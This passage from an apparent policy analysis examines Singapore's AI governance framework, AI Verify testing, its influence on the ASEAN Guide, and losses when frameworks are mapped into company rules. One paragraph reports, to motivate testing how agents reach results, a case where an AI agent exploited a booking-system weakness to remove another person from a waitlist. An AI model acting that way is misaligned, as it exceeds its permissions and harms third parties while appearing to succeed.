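| Accreditation, October 2026 | 5 testing firms | Outside checks on the testers, but not on any company's AI |

### The fifteen companies of 2020

When IMDA released the second edition of the Model Framework, it announced that "fifteen global companies" had taken up the framework. IMDA makes a weaker claim in a footnote to its *Singapore and World Economic Forum Driving AI Adoption and Innovation* (2020), where it counts "takeup and alignment" together and includes a school. The annexes name 15 organisations, so the fifteen seem to be 14 companies and Ngee Ann Polytechnic, a Singaporean college.

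All of them except the bank HSBC supplied a statement:

- Five said the framework had helped them develop or improve something. They were the Singaporean bank DBS, Mastercard, the American health company Omada Health, the Singaporean health technology firm UCARE.AI, and Ngee Ann Polytechnic.
- Five said their practices matched the framework, or that they used it to check processes they already had. They were Callsign, CUJO AI, pymetrics, Suade Labs and Symphony AyasdiAI, all technology firms.
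- Facebook, the ride-hailing company Grab, the drug company MSD and Visa welcomed or supported the framework without saying they had used it.

Only the first group claimed that the framework had influenced them, and only Mastercard and Omada Health in that group are based outside Singapore.

Some of the companies also probably adapted their statements from a draft someone sent them. CUJO AI and Suade Labs both called the framework "thorough and very useful in approaching difficult ethical AI governance issues", and Omada Health's statement contains nearly the same sentence. The three companies work in network security, financial reporting and health care, and are unlikely to have chosen the same words by chance. Sharing a draft is normal for a press release, but it makes their praise weak evidence.

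The case studies in the Model Framework are more useful because they describe what companies did. According to the PDPC, Mastercard scores each proposed AI project for risk. A high-risk project goes to a Governance Council that includes the chief data officer and the chief privacy officer, while a low-risk project can go straight to model development. The description does not limit this internal rule to Singapore. Mastercard said it used the framework as a reference point for its own practices, but it also said it had worked with the PDPC on the framework. The PDPC does not say when Mastercard set up the council, so Mastercard's rule may have shaped the framework rather than the other way around.

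CUJO AI, headquartered in the United States, is a clearer case of rules that apply abroad. A research board approves its AI systems, and staff in Finland receive a handbook with the company's code of ethics. But the code's principles are honesty, fairness, obeying the law and not trading principles for short-term advantage, which a company could have adopted without any influence from Singapore.

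Suade Labs makes software that helps banks comply with financial regulation. It leaves final decisions to human experts because a wrong answer could be expensive for its customers. It also lets people adjust the model, since some customers would rather have false alarms and others would rather miss a few relevant rules. The PDPC calls the first arrangement human-in-the-loop and the second human-over-the-loop, which are the framework's terms. These terms fit Suade's practice well, but Suade had a commercial reason to work this way regardless of the framework.

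### AI Verify's early users and members

Singapore's Ministry of Communications and Information announced in *Singapore launches worlds first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* (2022) that ten companies had "already tested and/or provided feedback". They were Amazon Web Services (AWS), DBS, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Singapore Airlines, Standard Chartered, UCARE.AI, X0PA.AI, and NCS, an IT company listed together with Singapore's Land Transport Authority. Given the "and/or", a company could be listed for commenting on the toolkit without running it.

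Later accounts omit this distinction. *U4SSC Case study Singapore*, published by the ITU, the United Nations telecoms agency, describes most of the same companies as having "participated in this test". The companies' own launch statements, which IMDA published, are more modest. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, applauded Singapore's leadership and did not mention a test. Singapore Airlines said it had contributed its expertise to the toolkit.

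Membership of the AI Verify Foundation has grown quickly. It launched in 2023 with seven premier members and more than 60 general members, according to Human Resources Online. It now has nine premier members: AWS, Dell, Google, IBM, IMDA, Microsoft, Red Hat, Resaro and Salesforce. The Foundation's *About the Foundation* describes it as a wholly owned subsidiary of IMDA, so one of the nine is its owner. The only recent count of general members, more than 180, comes from Tech Jacks Solutions, a vendor.

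These figures don't show how many members use the toolkit. In the AI Verify Foundation's *What our general members say*, most members express support or describe what they hope to gain. Bosch looks forward to exchanging knowledge with other companies, and the consultancy BGA sees a chance for companies to help shape testing and regulation. Several members, such as Armilla and AIQURIS, sell AI assessments, so they benefit when testing becomes more common, whichever framework people use.

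Amdocs, a software company, made a more specific promise to build the AI Verify toolkit into its services and try to extend this to its colleagues in the United States, Europe, the Middle East and Africa. This would mean testing outside Singapore, but the statement describes only a plan.

Companies that want to share their experience can fill in a Foundation form about which AI model they tested, why they chose AI Verify, and what they did afterwards. If the Foundation published answers from every member, including those that have never run the toolkit, outsiders could tell which members had used it.

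### The Pilot, the Sandbox and the accredited testers

The Global AI Assurance Pilot is better evidence because it tested particular products. It began in February 2025, and by May it had paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, 12 of the 17 applications were for internal users and five for customers or other outsiders.

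The participants mostly designed their own tests. They worried most about accuracy, compliance with the rules for their particular use, and harmful content. They rarely used ready-made test questions, except to check for harmful content in applications that outsiders would use. People or other language models judged the answers.

This makes it hard to say that the companies tested their products against a Singaporean standard. In many ways, Singapore was learning from them. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) drew on tests by more than 30 companies in the pilot and comments from more than 60 in a public consultation. IMDA turned what these companies knew into guidance that others could use, but only later users of the kit could show that its influence had spread.

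In July 2025 the pilot became a permanent programme called the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. By May 2026 it had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors and 12 geographies, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). The latest round had 13 cases, so the total of 30 appears to include the pilot's 17.

At least six of those 13 cases came from well-known Singaporean organisations, including Changi General Hospital and the Singapore Academy of Law. The clearest foreign example is Kasikorn Business Technology Group, the technology arm of a Thai bank. It worked with the testing firm Vulcan to check an internal chatbot in Thai, English, a mixture of the two, and Thai written in Roman letters. The number of geographies may exaggerate how far the tested products have spread because, in the pilot at least, the Foundation also counted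 the home countries of the testing firms.

The Sandbox also differs in scope from the Model Framework. The AI Verify Foundation limits it to technical testing of an application and excludes "process governance", such as who in the company is responsible for AI. A company could therefore complete a Sandbox test without adopting any of IMDA's advice on responsibilities or human oversight. The Sandbox does not give regulatory approval, so the company decides whether a bad result stops a launch.

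On 14 October 2026 IMDA launched a second test kit, this time for AI agents. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) describes a case in which someone in Australia asked an agent to book a gym class, and the agent exploited a weakness in the booking system to remove another person from the waitlist. The agent could have passed a test that only checked for a successful booking. IMDA's kit therefore also covers how an agent reached its result, including the tools it used, the information it opened and the permissions it respected or ignored.

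According to AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026), the kit has four steps: identify the risks, design tests, analyse the results and logs, and keep monitoring and retesting. IMDA consulted more than 20 companies that deploy or test AI, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Singtel. Being consulted does not mean they use the kit, which is less than two months old as of early December 2026.

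IMDA announced the first five accredited testing firms on the same day: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. To qualify, a firm has to pass checks on its technical ability, operations and finances. The accreditation covers particular kinds of testing, so a firm that is good at testing chatbots may not be accredited to test agents.

Four of the five had tested products in the Sandbox's latest round, so the scheme has so far mostly recognised firms that Singapore already worked with. Resaro is also a premier member of the Foundation that accredits it, and Human Resources Online reported in 2023 that premier members would help set the Foundation's strategy. This is a potential conflict of interest, and a foreign customer might prefer a more independent accreditor. The scheme will matter abroad if customers or regulators there start asking for accredited testers.

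### How Singapore's text entered the ASEAN Guide

The best evidence of influence abroad is in the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics, which ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed in February 2024. Hagemann noted that the guide resembles the Model Framework, but comparing the two texts is much more convincing.

| | Model Framework (2020) | ASEAN Guide (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Main areas | Four | The same four, under the same names |
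| Levels of human involvement | Human in, over or out of the loop | The same three |
| How to choose a level | A grid of the probability and severity of harm | The same grid, plus three named levels of risk |
| Guiding principles | Two | Seven |
| Audience | Organisations that deploy AI | Organisations and governments |
| Banned uses | None | None |

ASEAN's drafters clearly worked from Singapore's text. ASEAN (2024) describes the four areas almost word for word as the PDPC did. Both texts offer a method to help "organisations in setting its risk appetite", with the same grammatical error. Both explain that a person could not feasibly approve each decision in high-speed financial trading, and both use the example of a share-tipping algorithm that causes investors to behave like a herd. According to the National Law Review, ASEAN also adapted its risk assessment template from the PDPC's.

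ASEAN also changed Singapore's framework. It asks companies to consider the energy an AI system uses, warns against rubber-stamping by human reviewers, and gives more attention to cultural differences within the region. ASEAN also refers to work by NIST, the OECD, the EU and UNESCO, so Singapore was the main source but not the only one.

ASEAN also followed Singapore on generative AI. The OECD's *Model AI Governance Framework* page lists nine dimensions in Singapore's 2024 framework, ending with safety and alignment research, then AI for the public good. The main part of ASEAN's (2025) guide to generative AI ends with sections on the same two subjects, in the same order. ASEAN followed the 2024 framework in less than a year, after taking four years to reuse the 2020 text.

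Before ASEAN published its first guide, officials sent a confidential draft to technology companies including Meta, IBM and Google for comment, according to Reuters' *Southeast Asia eyes hands-off AI rules, defying EU ambitions* (2023). Wang (2024), in *Southeast Asia Artificial Intelligence Governance Guide in Formation*, found no public sign that any Chinese company had received the draft, although China is ASEAN's largest trading partner. It is unclear what the companies asked for or whether ASEAN changed the draft in response.

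EU officials had toured the region earlier in 2023 to persuade governments to follow the EU's approach, but ASEAN did not adopt the strictest parts of it. The final guide bans no uses and has no fixed list of high-risk systems (One Asia Lawyers, 2026). A company in Jakarta or Manila that follows the guide decides for itself which risks are acceptable, as it would under the Model Framework.

The guide includes case studies from four companies and two Singaporean public bodies. One company, the Philippine conglomerate Aboitiz, requires a management committee to vet all its AI-related processes and decisions. Another, the accounting and consulting firm EY, sorts its AI models into high, medium and low risk and sets human oversight accordingly. Both companies were already following these internal rules when ASEAN published the guide, so the guide cannot have caused them.

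The US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN Releases Regional Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* predicted that the guide would matter only to the extent that member states referred to it in their own strategies. Some may not want to. Wang reports that the speaker of the Philippine House of Representatives promised in January 2024 to propose a legal framework when his country chaired ASEAN in 2026. The Philippine government has a reason to want stronger rules than Singapore does, because workers in the country's large outsourcing industry could lose their jobs to AI.

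### Company policies and the framework for AI agents

Comparing the wording of company policies with Singapore's Model Framework could show whether companies borrowed from it. A similar comparison shows that LSEG's AI principles closely follow NIST's list. None of the statements and case studies on Singapore's lists contains a worldwide company policy that reproduces a distinctive part of the Model Framework. Mastercard's risk scoring and EY's three tiers come closest, but sorting projects by risk is common, and many frameworks recommend it.

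The grid of probability and severity is the first feature to look for in possible copies of Singapore's framework, especially if it appears next to the three levels of human involvement. Each is fairly common on its own, but the two together would be much stronger evidence of copying, as they were with ASEAN.

It is unclear whether any foreign government or company has copied the January 2026 framework on AI agents. Much of the early response came from companies offering ideas to IMDA. Computer Weekly quotes Google as saying it looked forward to "contributing best practices". If ASEAN moves as quickly as it did on generative AI, a regional text on agents could appear soon. IMDA's advice to block an action by default when no human is available to approve it would be a good provision to look for in that text as evidence of borrowing.

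### What would have happened without Singapore

ASEAN would probably have published an AI guide without Singapore's framework, because its digital plan for 2025 had already called for regional guidance. By 2023 the drafters could have built on the NIST AI RMF instead. They referred to NIST but kept Singapore's structure and many of its sentences. Singapore's framework therefore strongly influenced the text, though its influence is clear in only one region.

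The framework has influenced other governments' choices less than the shared wording suggests. Officials in three ASEAN countries told Reuters they thought the EU had moved too quickly, and Japan and South Korea also preferred lighter rules. Southeast Asian governments would likely have chosen a voluntary approach even without Singapore, which gave them a convenient text for a policy they already favoured. Outside the region, Singapore has promoted AI Verify in the playbook for small states that it wrote with Rwanda, and it has mapped its work to NIST's. These are signs of cooperation, but neither shows that another government changed a rule.

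Singapore has probably made a moderate difference to testing. NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 both call for some form of assessment, but unlike Singapore's Sandbox, neither comes with an introduction to a specialist firm, limited funding and a deadline of about three months. Without these, some of the 30 Sandbox tests would probably not have happened, and fewer companies would have published what they learned. Comparing participants with companies that applied to the Sandbox and did not get in, if there are any, would help show how many would have tested their products anyway.

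The case that Singapore's Model Framework affected company behaviour is strongest for its early years. When DBS, Mastercard and Omada Health said it had helped them, the NIST AI RMF was three years away and ISO/IEC 42001 nearly four, so they could not have used either. They could still have used the OECD's principles or the EU's ethics guidelines, both from 2019, or written their own rules, as Callsign did before it read Singapore's framework.

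Since 2023, companies have had little need for Singapore's text in particular. The AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library* promotes AI Verify as a way to meet the aims of NIST's framework and show alignment with ISO/IEC 42001 "without onerous cost". This is a sensible way to attract users, but many of them would have done similar work under the other two. IBM's head of government affairs in Asia, praising the draft ASEAN Guide, compared it to NIST's framework, even though much of the Guide's text came from Singapore. NIST (2024) also lists IBM and Google, both premier members of the AI Verify Foundation, as members of its AI safety consortium.

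Singapore therefore seems to have had little effect so far on what multinationals do outside the country. Amdocs could be a useful test. If its American staff run AI Verify on products for American customers, who could just as easily ask for NIST's framework, Singapore will have changed how a company works in a market where it has no authority.

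## What is lost when a framework is rewritten as company rules

Singapore's framework may be hard to spot in company policies partly because companies rarely keep a framework's wording. A multinational faces several frameworks and laws at once, and its compliance staff have to combine them into one set of rules that engineers can follow. A national standards body can keep the original wording, as the Bureau of Indian Standards did in *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2024), which reproduces ISO/IEC 42001 "without deviations".

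### From several frameworks to one internal standard

Suppose a company sells CV-screening software in Singapore, the United States and the EU. Its compliance team might turn the advice on human oversight into a company rule in five steps:

1. The team lists the texts it faces. The EU AI Act will bind the company, American customers ask about the NIST AI RMF, Singaporean customers ask about the Model Framework and AI Verify, and the sales department wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.
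2. It uses crosswalks to find the provisions on human oversight in each text.
3. It merges them into one control: "A trained recruiter can overrule or stop the screening tool."
4. It writes the control into an internal standard that binds staff: "No team may release a screening tool until a recruiter has stopped it in a test."
5. It assigns an owner and evidence. The head of product keeps a dated record of each test.

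The resulting rule is decent, and arguably firmer than some of the texts it is based on. But the Model Framework calls on companies to consider how much a human should be involved in a particular decision, and by step 3 the rule no longer includes this.

The need for evidence also affects which rules the team keeps. The team can easily file a record that a recruiter stopped the tool on 3 March, but documenting whether recruiters feel free to disagree with the tool is much harder. The team is therefore more likely to drop a rule about that freedom, even though oversight depends on it.

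Dhiman recommends a similar process. A company lists and classifies its AI systems, builds a reusable set of controls for each level of risk, designs evidence that serves several frameworks, and updates all of this as the rules change. The result is a single register of controls that the company can show to a certification auditor, a customer who asks about NIST, or an EU authority. Dhiman also wants every control linked to the provisions it came from, so that staff can go back to the original wording.

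### Three crosswalks

NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* page lists crosswalks, some by NIST and some by outside organisations, between the NIST AI RMF and other texts. The listing rules require contributors to describe the NIST framework accurately, but do not require the same accuracy about the other text. NIST staff review each submission against these rules. NIST warns that a listing does not imply that either text fully covers the other.

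| Crosswalk | Supplied by | What it matches |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI RMF to AI Verify (October 2023) | NIST | 19 broad categories to item numbers |
| Generative AI Profile to AI Verify (May 2025) | IMDA | 212 suggested actions to item numbers |
| NIST AI RMF to ISO/IEC 42001 | Microsoft | 72 provisions to clause headings |

None of them records whether two matched provisions call for the same thing or only touch on the same subject.

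The NIST (2023) crosswalk maps the category Govern 1 to 17 AI Verify entries under nine headings, from transparency to fairness. Govern 1 contains seven provisions, on subjects as different as legal requirements and retiring old systems. A compliance team has to read both texts to tell which of the 17 entries belongs to which provision.

*Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore’s AI Verify Testing Framework*, by the American privacy think tank FPF, describes the crosswalk as a guide to using one framework to meet the criteria of the other. This is more optimistic than NIST's own warning. The paper also explains that the crosswalk leaves out AI Verify's technical tests because the NIST framework has no testing software to match them to. A company could still use those tests to meet NIST's advice on measuring fairness, for instance. But the crosswalk covers only the process checks, which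 mostly produce documents, and omits the software that can find a fault in a model.

The crosswalk published by NIST (2025) is much more detailed, since it goes through the Generative AI Profile action by action. It consists entirely of codes, so a reader needs both original documents to understand it. IMDA matches 19 of the 212 actions to a single item, Accountability 9.10.1. A company that completed that item could mark all 19 American suggestions as done, although one process check is unlikely to cover everything in them.

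In the 2023 version, 13 of the 19 NIST categories had a match under AI Verify's principle of human agency and oversight. In the 2025 version, only one of the 212 actions did. Four of the five actions under Govern 3.2, NIST's provision on roles in human oversight, now map to an accountability item instead. FPF says the accountability principle concerns proper management oversight during development, while human agency concerns preserving people's ability to make decisions. A company can therefore manage a project's development well and still release a product that its users cannot overrule.

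The drop means that a company could get quite different controls depending on which crosswalk it used. It does not mean that IMDA cares less about oversight, because the two crosswalks start from different NIST documents and the 2025 one may just match more strictly.

Numbering also causes problems. In 2023, the NIST categories on third-party suppliers mapped to Accountability 9.5, but in 2025 most of the actions on checking suppliers map to Accountability 9.7.1. The AI Verify Foundation seems to have renumbered its items when it extended the framework to generative AI. A company that stored only the codes in 2023 may now have controls that refer to the wrong requirements.

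Microsoft's crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42001, which NIST hosts, gives the full wording of NIST's provisions but only the headings of the ISO ones. It uses the final draft of the standard and contains small errors. Govern 5.2 appears twice with different matches. In the row for Govern 3.2, code B.3.2 is labeled "Management review inputs", but elsewhere it is labeled "AI roles and responsibilities". A team that copied the label instead of the code could treat human oversight as a topic for management review.

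### Set-theory mapping

A more precise kind of crosswalk treats each provision as a set of things to do. The Secure Controls Framework is a published catalogue of controls that companies can adopt as their merged list. It uses five relations, based on a NIST report, to compare a requirement *R* from a law or framework with a control *C* in the catalogue.

| Relation | Meaning | Does doing only *C* satisfy *R*? |
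|---|---|---|
| Equal | *R* and *C* ask for the same things | Yes |
| Subset | Everything in *R* is also in *C*, which is broader | Yes |
| Superset | *R* contains everything in *C* and more | No |
| Intersects | They share something, but each has parts the other lacks | No |
| None | They share nothing | No |

The requirements lost in the rewrite are those in the framework but not in the company's rules. Suppose the framework includes testing the system, telling users and keeping logs, while the company's rules cover testing the system, keeping logs and training staff. To follow the framework, the company still has to tell users. A plain crosswalk, a table that maps one document's provisions to another's, would list the two as a match because they overlap, without showing the missing requirement.

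Here are some rows from the Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) for the NIST AI RMF. The mapping also scores the strength of each match, up to 10.

| NIST provision | Control | Relation and strength | How the texts compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern 1: policies on AI risk are in place, transparent and effective | AAT-01, AI governance | Subset, 10 | Nearly the same sentence |
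| Govern 4: teams have a culture that considers and communicates AI risk | RSK-12, risk culture | Equal, 10 | The control covers all technology risk, so "subset" would be more accurate |
| Govern 3: workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility are priorities in managing AI risk | AAT-06, fairness and bias | Equal, 10 | The provision is about who manages the risk; the control is about whom the AI profiles unfairly |
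| Govern 3.2: roles for "human-AI configurations" and oversight | AAT-08, assigned responsibilities | Intersects, 5 | The control has "AI configurations", without the human |

The Govern 3 row is wrong because it equates diversity in the team managing AI risks with preventing software from discriminating. A company could have either without the other. The mistake may soon matter, because the White House has told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion. If NIST deletes Govern 3, a company relying on this row might conclude that its control against biased software no longer has a basis.

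In the Govern 3.2 row, omitting the word "human" from "human-AI configuration" changes the work being assigned. A human-AI configuration is an arrangement of people and software, such as a recruiter who reviews a ranking before inviting anyone to an interview. An AI configuration sounds like a set of software settings, so the company could easily give the first half of the control to an IT administrator. The second half still assigns responsibility for overseeing AI systems, so the company would not lose oversight altogether.

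Keeping only the matches with the highest strength scores can also discard the relevant control. Govern 3.2 is matched to four controls. Two are general controls, one on publishing security documents and one on operational security, and each has a strength of 8. AAT-08, the only one of the four that mentions overseeing AI, has a strength of 5.

Even so, naming the relation is an improvement because it gives readers a claim they can check. If the catalogue had only listed the two texts side by side, nobody could have shown that the Govern 3 row was wrong. Checking is harder for ISO/IEC 42001, which companies have to buy. The Secure Controls Framework's mapping omits the standard's wording and refers readers to ISO's shop.

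### What happens to a rule on retiring AI systems

Under Govern 1.7 of the NIST AI RMF, an organisation should have procedures for "decommissioning and phasing out AI systems safely", without increasing risks or becoming less trustworthy. Microsoft's crosswalk matches this provision to a single ISO item, headed "AI system operation and monitoring".

Aviso Consultancy gives the content of that ISO control. An organisation should define and document what it needs for the system's ongoing operation, including at least monitoring, repairs, updates and support. This overlaps with Govern 1.7, since monitoring can reveal that it is time to retire a system. But a company that followed only this control would have no plan for the retirement itself. When the maker of the CV-screening software withdrew an old model, for example, nobody would have to:

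- decide who can order the withdrawal, and on what grounds
- warn employers who still rely on the model and give them time to replace it
- delete or archive applicants' data and cancel the model's access to customers' systems
- check whether other software still uses its scores

NIST does not list these tasks in Govern 1.7 either, but a company could hardly retire a system safely without considering them.

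The crosswalk's match leaves out retiring an AI system, but ISO/IEC 42001 as a whole may cover it. *Understanding ISO 42001 Annex A Control A.6*, a guide from the compliance software vendor ISMS.online, describes the standard's life-cycle controls as running from conception to decommissioning. Someone who read the whole standard might therefore plan for retirement, while someone who relied on the crosswalk would find nothing about it under operation and monitoring and could reasonably assume that routine maintenance was enough.

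The Secure Controls Framework does better by matching Govern 1.7 to five controls, all marked "intersects". They deal with disposing of equipment, moving or archiving data (the control named "Decommissioning"), controlling changes to software, reviewing outdated technology, and replacing products that their makers no longer support. The five cover much of the work, but they come from information security and contain little about people. If a hospital switched off a system that had sorted its scans for years, the staff might be out of practice at sorting them themselves. Govern 1.7 is meant to prevent this kind of increase in risk, but none of the five controls clearly addresses it.

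IMDA matches the two retirement actions in the Generative AI Profile to an accountability item, and one of them also to a security item. It also matches two of the four actions on deactivating misbehaving systems to the same accountability item. AI Verify therefore probably has a process for switching systems off, and a company working only from Microsoft's crosswalk would miss it.

### Why matches do not chain

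A company with three frameworks may have a crosswalk from A to B and another from B to C, but none from A to C. It is tempting to join the two. With invented frameworks, the numbers stand for four tasks:

- 1 = plan how to retire the system
- 2 = monitor the system for faults
- 3 = install updates
- 4 = train support staff

Suppose framework A includes a retirement plan and monitoring, framework B includes monitoring and updates, and framework C includes updates and one other measure. A and B overlap on monitoring, and B and C overlap on updates, but A and C share nothing. A company that did everything in C and followed the matches through B back to A would believe it had covered part of A, even though it had neither a retirement plan nor any monitoring.

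"Equal" and "subset" relations chain, because if everything in A is in B and everything in B is in C, then everything in A is in C. "Intersects" is by far the most common relation in the rows on NIST's Govern function, and it does not chain, because A and C can each overlap with B without overlapping with each other.

Combining published crosswalks can make a company appear to meet a requirement when it may not. IMDA matches the Generative AI Profile's actions under Govern 1.7 to AI Verify's Accountability 9.4.1, and Microsoft matches Govern 1.7 to the ISO item on operation and monitoring. A reader who combined the two could conclude that an ISO-certified company already does what Accountability 9.4.1 requires. But if Accountability 9.4.1 is about switching systems off, as its other matches suggest, the certificate might not show that the company meets it.

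A central catalogue has the same problem. In the Secure Controls Framework, Govern 1.3 (matching the amount of risk management to the company's risk tolerance) and Govern 3.2 (human oversight) both intersect with the same operational security control. But they may not overlap with each other, and someone has to compare their wording directly to find out.

### Human oversight in five texts

Singapore's Model Framework gives companies a grid of the probability and severity of harm to help them decide whether a human should make each decision, monitor the AI and take over when necessary, or leave the decision to the AI. Each company sets how much risk it will accept, so two companies could put the same recruitment tool in the same box of the grid and still choose different levels of human involvement.

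The NIST AI RMF has no such grid and leaves the company to decide what good oversight looks like. Under Govern 3.2, the company should define roles in oversight, and under Map 3.5 it should define, assess and document its oversight processes. Under Manage 2.4, it should have ways to disengage or deactivate a system whose results are inconsistent with its intended use.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is more specific but covers only high-risk systems. A provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, override the output, and stop the system with a button or similar procedure. For remote biometric identification, at least two people generally must confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

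ISO/IEC 42001 addresses oversight through the company's objectives. None of the ISO headings that Microsoft's crosswalk matches to Govern 3.2 or Map 3.5 contains the word "oversight". The standard's guidance on objectives for responsible use suggests human reviewers with the authority to override a system, but leaves the company to decide where it needs them. The crosswalk matches Manage 2.4, on switching systems off, to headings about intended use, user information, technical documentation and development processes, so a team reading only the headings might write a manual without building a way to switch the system off.

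Microsoft (2022) released the full second version of its Responsible AI Standard, its internal rules for product teams. Goal A5 covers human oversight and applies to all the company's AI systems. The table compares Goal A5 with the other four texts. "Kept" means only that the element is present, because NIST and ISO published their texts after this version of Microsoft's.

| Element of oversight | Found in | Microsoft's 2022 rule |
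|---|---|---|
| Overseers understand the system and interpret its behaviour | Article 14 | Kept |
| Overseers stay aware of automation bias | Article 14 | Kept, in almost the same words |
| Overseers can override or interrupt the system | Article 14, ISO guidance | Kept, but weakened to guidance where another company controls the design |
| Particular people are responsible | NIST AI RMF | Kept, and recorded in an impact assessment |
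| Probability and severity decide how much humans are involved | Model Framework | Dropped |
| Two people confirm a biometric match | Article 14 | Dropped from this goal, though Microsoft has separate rules for restricted uses |
| A system that fails the requirement may not go on sale | Article 14 | Weakened to a plan for managing the gap |
| Staff test oversight in realistic conditions before release | NIST asks for assessment in general terms | Added in detail |
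| The rule covers every AI system | Article 14 covers only high-risk systems | Added |

Microsoft probably took its wording on automation bias from the European Commission's draft of April 2021. The draft described a "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output. Fourteen months later, Microsoft's standard used the phrase "possible tendency of over-relying on outputs", followed by the same term, "automation bias", in brackets. However, Microsoft wrote the first version of its standard in 2019 and may already have used similar words there.

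If so, Microsoft took a European rule that was not yet law and applied it to all its AI systems, including those that would never count as high-risk under the Act. This is better evidence of a voluntary Brussels effect than a company's mention of the Act in an annual report. But Microsoft expected to come under the Act eventually, so it may have wanted to prepare early and found a single rule simpler.

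The loss occurs at release. Product teams must set release criteria for oversight and test a near-final version against them. If the system fails, the team consults its reviewers, then writes and files a plan for managing the gap until it can close it. Reviewers might well refuse to release a bad product, but the rule does not require them to. On the ladder of safety content, the rule is a required test with a threshold that does not by itself stop deployment.

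Other parts of the same standard vary in strictness. For fairness, teams set a maximum difference in performance between groups. If the system exceeds it, they must reconsider the design, document any justification and tell customers about the remaining difference, but they do not have to hold the product back. The rule on fitness for purpose is stronger. When evidence shows that a system is not fit for a use, the team must withdraw that use from its customer materials and warn current customers, close the gap, or discontinue the system.

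Microsoft has since rewritten the standard, and its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) outlines the new version. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams contributed, and the company analysed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws. The requirements now follow NIST's terms. Core requirements apply to every system, and additional ones apply to particular cases such as AI agents. The report also describes a release review, which Microsoft added to NIST's four functions as a separate stage.

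A new chapter covers AI applications that Microsoft buys from other companies. It requires a way to override or halt the system and suitable training for the people who supervise it. These requirements partly fill a gap that the 2022 version left to guidance. The chapter also bars applications in restricted categories. For everything else, teams assess the risks, reduce them where appropriate, and document what remains "along with the rationale for proceeding". Microsoft therefore blocks some applications because of their purpose, but its outline does not mention a test score that would automatically block one.

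Microsoft also wrote the crosswalk in which oversight and shutdown are barely visible under headings about documents. Its own rules keep far more of both, so a poor crosswalk doesn't necessarily lead to a poor standard. But Microsoft had the resources to have dozens of people read the originals. A smaller company that relied on the crosswalk instead would be more likely to leave out the same material.

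### The case for using crosswalks anyway

Without crosswalks, a company may still not read every framework carefully. In the usual case Dhiman describes, the security team pursues ISO certification, the engineers use NIST's framework, and the lawyers interpret the EU AI Act on their own. The company then has several AI system inventories and oversight procedures, which may contradict each other. An engineer given two incompatible instructions will probably follow the easier one.

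The main argument for crosswalks is that they reduce costs, which FPF reports was an aim of the joint work by IMDA and NIST. Using a central list saves more work as the number of frameworks grows, because matching *n* frameworks to the list takes only *n* crosswalks, while comparing them in pairs takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2. For 10 frameworks, that is 10 crosswalks instead of 45. The Secure Controls Framework covers more than 262 laws, regulations and frameworks, which would need over 34,000 crosswalks if compared in pairs. Writing that many is impractical, so comparing texts on this scale means accepting some loss from using a central list. How much money companies save in practice is less clear, and Dhiman leaves measuring the reduction in duplicated work to future research.

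West, Hubbard and Friedman, who compared several AI frameworks for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, see the NIST AI RMF, AI Verify and ISO/IEC 42001 as complementary, with respective strengths in risk management, testing and certification. A company that knew only the ISO standard might learn from a crosswalk that AI Verify has software for testing fairness.

Merging frameworks can even produce a stricter rule than any of the originals. If one framework includes tasks 1 and 2 and another includes tasks 2 and 3, a company can require all three tasks or only task 2. Requiring all three is safer, and it is simple when the frameworks differ only in degree. If one calls for a yearly review and another for a review before each release, the company can do both. Requiring only task 2 is cheaper, and easy to present as alignment with both frameworks, since both include it.

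Some differences cannot be merged this way. Dhiman notes that the EU AI Act assigns risk mainly by a system's intended use, whereas NIST asks the company to measure risk in context. A credit-scoring system can be high-risk under EU law even if a bank's own measurements find little danger. He recommends recording both results, so that a low measured risk never overrides a legal duty. He also warns against treating an ISO certificate as proof of compliance with the Act, because the certificate covers how the company manages AI, while Article 14 concerns whether people can oversee a particular system. Once the EU adopts official technical standards under the Act, following them will create a legal presumption that the system complies, but ISO/IEC 42001 certification alone does not.

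A company can avoid much of the remaining loss by adding a column to its register where staff record what each control omits from the original provision. For Govern 1.7, the entry beside "operation and monitoring" would be "no plan for retirement", and someone would have to write that plan or explain why the company does not need one.

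## How much of the safety content reaches daily practice

A company can keep every provision of a framework in its internal standard and still release a product that nobody tested properly. To learn how often this happens, researchers can read what companies publish or ask the people who do the work, though each method misses something the other reveals.

### What companies report, rung by rung

The AICDI dataset covers what 2,972 companies disclose about their AI practices as well as their promises. The table orders the results by level of safety content, from general principles to outside verification. Having an AI strategy only roughly matches the first level, since many strategies are mainly about growth.

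| Rung | What the company reports | Share of all companies | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle | An AI strategy or guidelines | 43.7% | 1,300 |
| Assigned responsibility | A board or committee oversees AI | 40% | 1,190 |
| Assigned responsibility | A team or other resource for AI governance | 31% | 920 |
| Assigned responsibility | It can trace a system's ethical impacts to whoever is responsible | 15.4% | 460 |
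| Assigned responsibility | A policy to ensure that a human oversees AI systems | 12.4% | 370 |
| Assessment or test | An AI impact assessment of any kind | 28% | 836 |
| Assessment or test | Controls against bias | 9% | 270 |
| Assessment or test | A human rights impact assessment | 7% | 210 |
| Outside verification | A third-party audit for bias | 0.2% | 5 |

The threshold rung is missing because the governance results include no figure for companies that would hold back a product after a bad result.

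The steepest drop is between general oversight of AI and responsibility for particular systems. About 40% of companies report that a board or committee oversees AI, but less than half as many can say who is responsible for a system's ethical impacts, and fewer still have a policy on human oversight. A board can oversee AI in general at a quarterly meeting, while a human oversight policy requires someone to watch a particular system and have the power to step in.

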